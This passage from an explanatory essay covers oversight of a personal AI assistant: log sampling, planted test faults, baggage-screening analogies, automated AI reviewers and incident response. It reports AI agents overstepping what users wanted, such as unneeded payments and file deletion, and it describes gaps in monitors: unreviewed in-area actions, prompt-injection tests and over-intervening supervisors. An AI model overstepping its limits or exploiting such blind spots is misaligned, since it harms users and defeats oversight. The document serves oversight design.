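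A designer could keep trivial actions from dominating the last measure by using the weights from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of software that decides what an agent may do. *Ajar* gives a weight of 1 to a reversible action that affects only the user and 27 to an irreversible one that affects money or another person. Suppose the assistant misfiles nine drafts and sends one tax return to a stranger. Ruth can reverse 90% of these actions, but those account for only 25% of the weighted harm.

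*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists two similar measures, detection delay and unrecovered effects. An assistant's accuracy can't replace such measures. The paper cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to make them equally reliable.

### Reading a random sample of the log

Suppose the assistant took 2,000 actions in the past 20 days, and ten of them were bad. Reading every entry would take Ruth almost three hours at five seconds each, so she reads 50 at random, which takes about four minutes. Each entry has a 0.5% chance of being bad. The chance that her sample includes at least one bad action is

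1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

She would need to read about 600 entries for a 95% chance. The formula allows the same entry to come up twice. If she never reads an entry twice, about 520 are enough.

She also has to recognise a bad entry when she sees it. If she recognises only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers blocked dangerous commands, her chance of catching at least one of the ten falls from 22% to about 3%. Even if she read all 2,000 entries, her chance would be only 77%. Making entries easier to judge may therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

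Choosing which actions to sample helps too. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 actions were irreversible and all ten bad ones were among them. If Ruth read 50 of those 100, her chance of recognising at least one bad action would rise from 3% to about half, even if she were no better at judging each one. She should still read a few of the other entries, in case the bad actions are there.

A random sample with no faults in it can be used to estimate an upper limit on the share of actions that are bad. If that share is p, the probability that a sample of n contains no bad actions is about (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After finding nothing wrong in 50 entries, Ruth can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the actions are bad, which could still mean 120 of the 2,000. Finding nothing wrong in 300 would lower the limit to 1%. Both figures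 assume that she recognises every bad entry. If she recognises only 13.6% of them, finding nothing wrong in 300 entries leaves the limit at about 7%.

The rule of three works only for random samples. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them after software has filtered and summarised the flags. This may be a sensible way to look for the worst cases, but the 50 are not a random sample. Even if all of them were harmless, the rule would give no upper limit on how common faults are in the other flagged records, or in those the monitors never flagged.

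### Planted threats in airport baggage

Bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that no airport could measure a screener's skill from real ones. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was an inserted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Seeing threats more often should also help screeners, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

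Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one. The researchers compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

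Scores on planted items therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones, so someone who catches 90% of planted items will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. Ruth would probably also catch a smaller share of real problems than of planted ones.

Scoring one person also takes many plants. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. With one plant in each monthly notice, Ruth would need more than eight years to see 100. By pooling results, a designer can measure much sooner how well the notice works across all users, without scoring any of them. If 1,000 people each received one plant and 136 noticed it, the estimated catch rate would be 13.6%, with a margin of error of about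 two percentage points.

Reviewers may learn to recognize planted test items rather than real threats. In X-ray baggage screening, some planted images look artificial, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a study in which 83 screeners examined 600 images that other screeners had rated for such flaws. Threats that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find, but this flaw affected only about one image in six. The researchers estimated that removing it would raise the share of missed plants from 11.7% to 12.8%.

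Flaws were much more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray than onto a packed bag. By analogy, a designer should plant test problems among ordinary activity. Ruth would soon learn to recognise a file called "test.pdf" that disappears at midnight on the first of every month as a test.

### Training people with failures

Planted failures can also teach people to check. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail, but it failed during training for only half of them, raising no alarm for two of ten faults.

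In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the problem the first time an alarm failed to sound, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from their training.

The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with the opposite result. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

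People therefore seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. If Ruth's notice contained a planted error about a transfer, she might read later notices more carefully but never wonder what they had left out. She would also need a second kind of plant, a harmless event that the notice omits.

In a larger experiment, experiencing a wrong diagnosis did reduce errors of the same kind. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar simulation in *Misuse of automation*. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had already experienced one at the start of the session, two (4.5%) followed the final one, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). Five of these eleven had opened all the information they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but four of the five seem to have looked at it without taking it in. A record that Ruth opened the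 right page would therefore not prove that she had checked it.

In these experiments, exposure to failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments lasted only hours, so they do not show whether one planted failure would still affect Ruth's behaviour a year later.

### What planted checks cost

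A planted problem can cause a false alarm. If the notice reports a transfer that never happened, Ruth may spend an hour on the phone to her bank. The program should tell her it was a test as soon as she responds, or after a day or so if she doesn't. It should never plant anything that could send her to the police or alarm a client. A sharing link to an empty document would be safer than a fake theft.

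Planted faults can also damage trust in a good assistant. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust fell sharply after one early failure. It recovered slowly while the aid gave correct diagnoses, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. After a planted fault, Ruth might disconnect an assistant that had done nothing wrong. She should agree to the checks beforehand, and the program should explain afterwards that the fault was artificial.

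If she gets used to planted problems, she may dismiss a real warning as another test. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may think a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains nothing planted. They recommend keeping covert tests as well. In Ruth's case, an outside examiner could occasionally insert a problem into the resource itself, such as the empty shared document, to test each step from log to notice to user. Because the examiner would know exactly when the problem began, the test would also measure the time from fault to notice.

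Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test people who oversee agents at work, and giving anyone who misses them a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may use the results to judge performance, and that people may aim for a good score instead of good oversight. Their remedies for missed errors don't suit someone at home who has chosen not to look. If Ruth keeps missing planted errors, the designer should narrow the assistant's access or improve the notice.

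### Letting another model review the work

Another AI model can review actions continuously without losing attention, but it can still miss problems. As described earlier, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. It leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which matter most for a neglected account.

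OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent overstepped. But it examines only actions that would reach outside the agent's restricted working area. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside that area and went unreviewed. If Ruth's drive counted as part of the working area, the assistant could delete her files without this kind of reviewer examining the action.

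Outside researchers have tested Anthropic's reviewer too. Sharma and colleagues gave it and four other protective systems requests that an agent's task did not need, such as a payment to a stranger while the agent was updating a rent order. Weighted by potential harm, Anthropic's reviewer allowed about 30% of these requests, while the others allowed between 8% and 13%. It refused at most 2.5% of legitimate requests, while the others refused between 5% and 40%. The comparison is imperfect because the agent did not issue every request the researchers wanted to test on Anthropic's reviewer, but it suggests that the reviewer rarely interrupts partly because it allows more requests that the task does not need.

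A reviewer that intervenes too readily can also cause problems. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models that supervised other agents as they worked. Four rarely raised false alarms, but the fifth, GPT-6 Luna, intervened in 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. These interventions did little damage in the test, but needlessly blocking a payment could do more.

The most encouraging result is Anthropic's earlier comparison of real sessions that its monitoring had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These figures do not show how often harm occurs in all sessions, and the comparison could reverse if monitoring flagged a larger share of automated sessions. For example, if it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones, the flagged sessions would include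 about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automated ones. Anthropic's article does not give the flagging rates.

The article also reports a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude with automated review. The attacks were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%, but if repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Even without the reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the result is little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

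Independent tests are desirable because Anthropic sells the product and wants customers to let it run longer without interruption. Still, the company did publish the unflattering 17% figure, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The evidence supports using an automated reviewer in place of a user who approves nearly everything. But most of these results come from programming, so they don't show that such a reviewer can be the only safeguard on a mailbox or a bank account.

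### Who inspects the reviewer

Wu built an automated observer to do part of the work of finding failures, which people had been doing. It first applied fixed rules based on past incidents, then passed anything suspicious to a language model. During development, the observer itself failed silently ten times. It contaminated its own evidence file, twice reported that a working mechanism had failed, and at one point had no effect although it was supposed to be active.

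In tests, the observer's rules detected all six examples of known failures but none of four new kinds. Of the 24 past incidents Wu labelled, 16 had left no trace in the output, so the observer could not have found them. It then ran for 12 days without raising an alarm, and Wu reported its accuracy as undefined. Wu had committed to this before the trial so that nobody could later present the lack of alarms as a success.

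Someone in charge of an automated reviewer can check it in three ways:

- They can regularly give it known bad actions, to confirm that it is running and still catches them.
- They can switch off one rule at a time in a test copy. If the reviewer catches just as much without a rule, that rule may be doing nothing.
- They can read a random sample of the actions it allowed, because its list of blocked actions contains none of its misses.

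The inspector should not work for the team that built the reviewer, and the assistant should not choose the sample. For Ruth, the inspector could be the independent examiner who compares the logs without warning. The examiner could also make mistakes, but the job would be manageable because it covers only a few hundred entries and a set of known tests, instead of everything the assistant does.

### After someone finds a fault

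Suppose the examiner finds that someone used the assistant's token to create public sharing links for four of Ruth's tax files, and that the assistant's own log doesn't mention them. The response has five steps:

1. Stop the access. Withdraw the drive grant on the drive company's page, switch off the four links and pause the jobs on the laptop. Until the cause is clear, pause the assistant's other grants too, because whoever created the links may control the assistant itself. Send Ruth a short warning by text message at the same time.
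2. Preserve the records. Before anyone repairs anything, copy both logs, the links' settings and any record of who opened them to a place the assistant can't reach. The assistant should not help to clean up, because it could destroy the evidence by accident or on an attacker's instructions.
3. Trace what else the grant reached. List everything the token did since the last date when the drive was known to be sound, and look for passwords in the files it read. The laptop holds a copy of the whole drive, so it needs the same search. Stopping too early is risky, as it was at Context.ai, which announced the probable theft of users' tokens only weeks after it had found the intruder.
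4. Undo what can be undone. Restore damaged files from versions that predate the fault, without overwriting changes Ruth has made since. Nobody can take back a tax return that a stranger has downloaded, so the remedy there is to change any exposed passwords and warn the bank.
5. Tell the user the full story. Ruth needs to know when the fault began, when someone noticed it, what is back to normal and what isn't. She also needs a list of the things only she can do, such as telling a client whose details were in the files.

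The dates in this account give the time from fault to notice and the share of harm that was still reversible, which are two of the five measures. If Ruth reconnects the drive, the new grant should cover only the contracts folder and not allow sharing. The examiner should also add a harmless version of the fault to the planted checks, such as a public link to an empty file. Checks built from past faults are good at catching the same faults again, but as Wu's four new cases show, they may entirely miss new kinds of fault.
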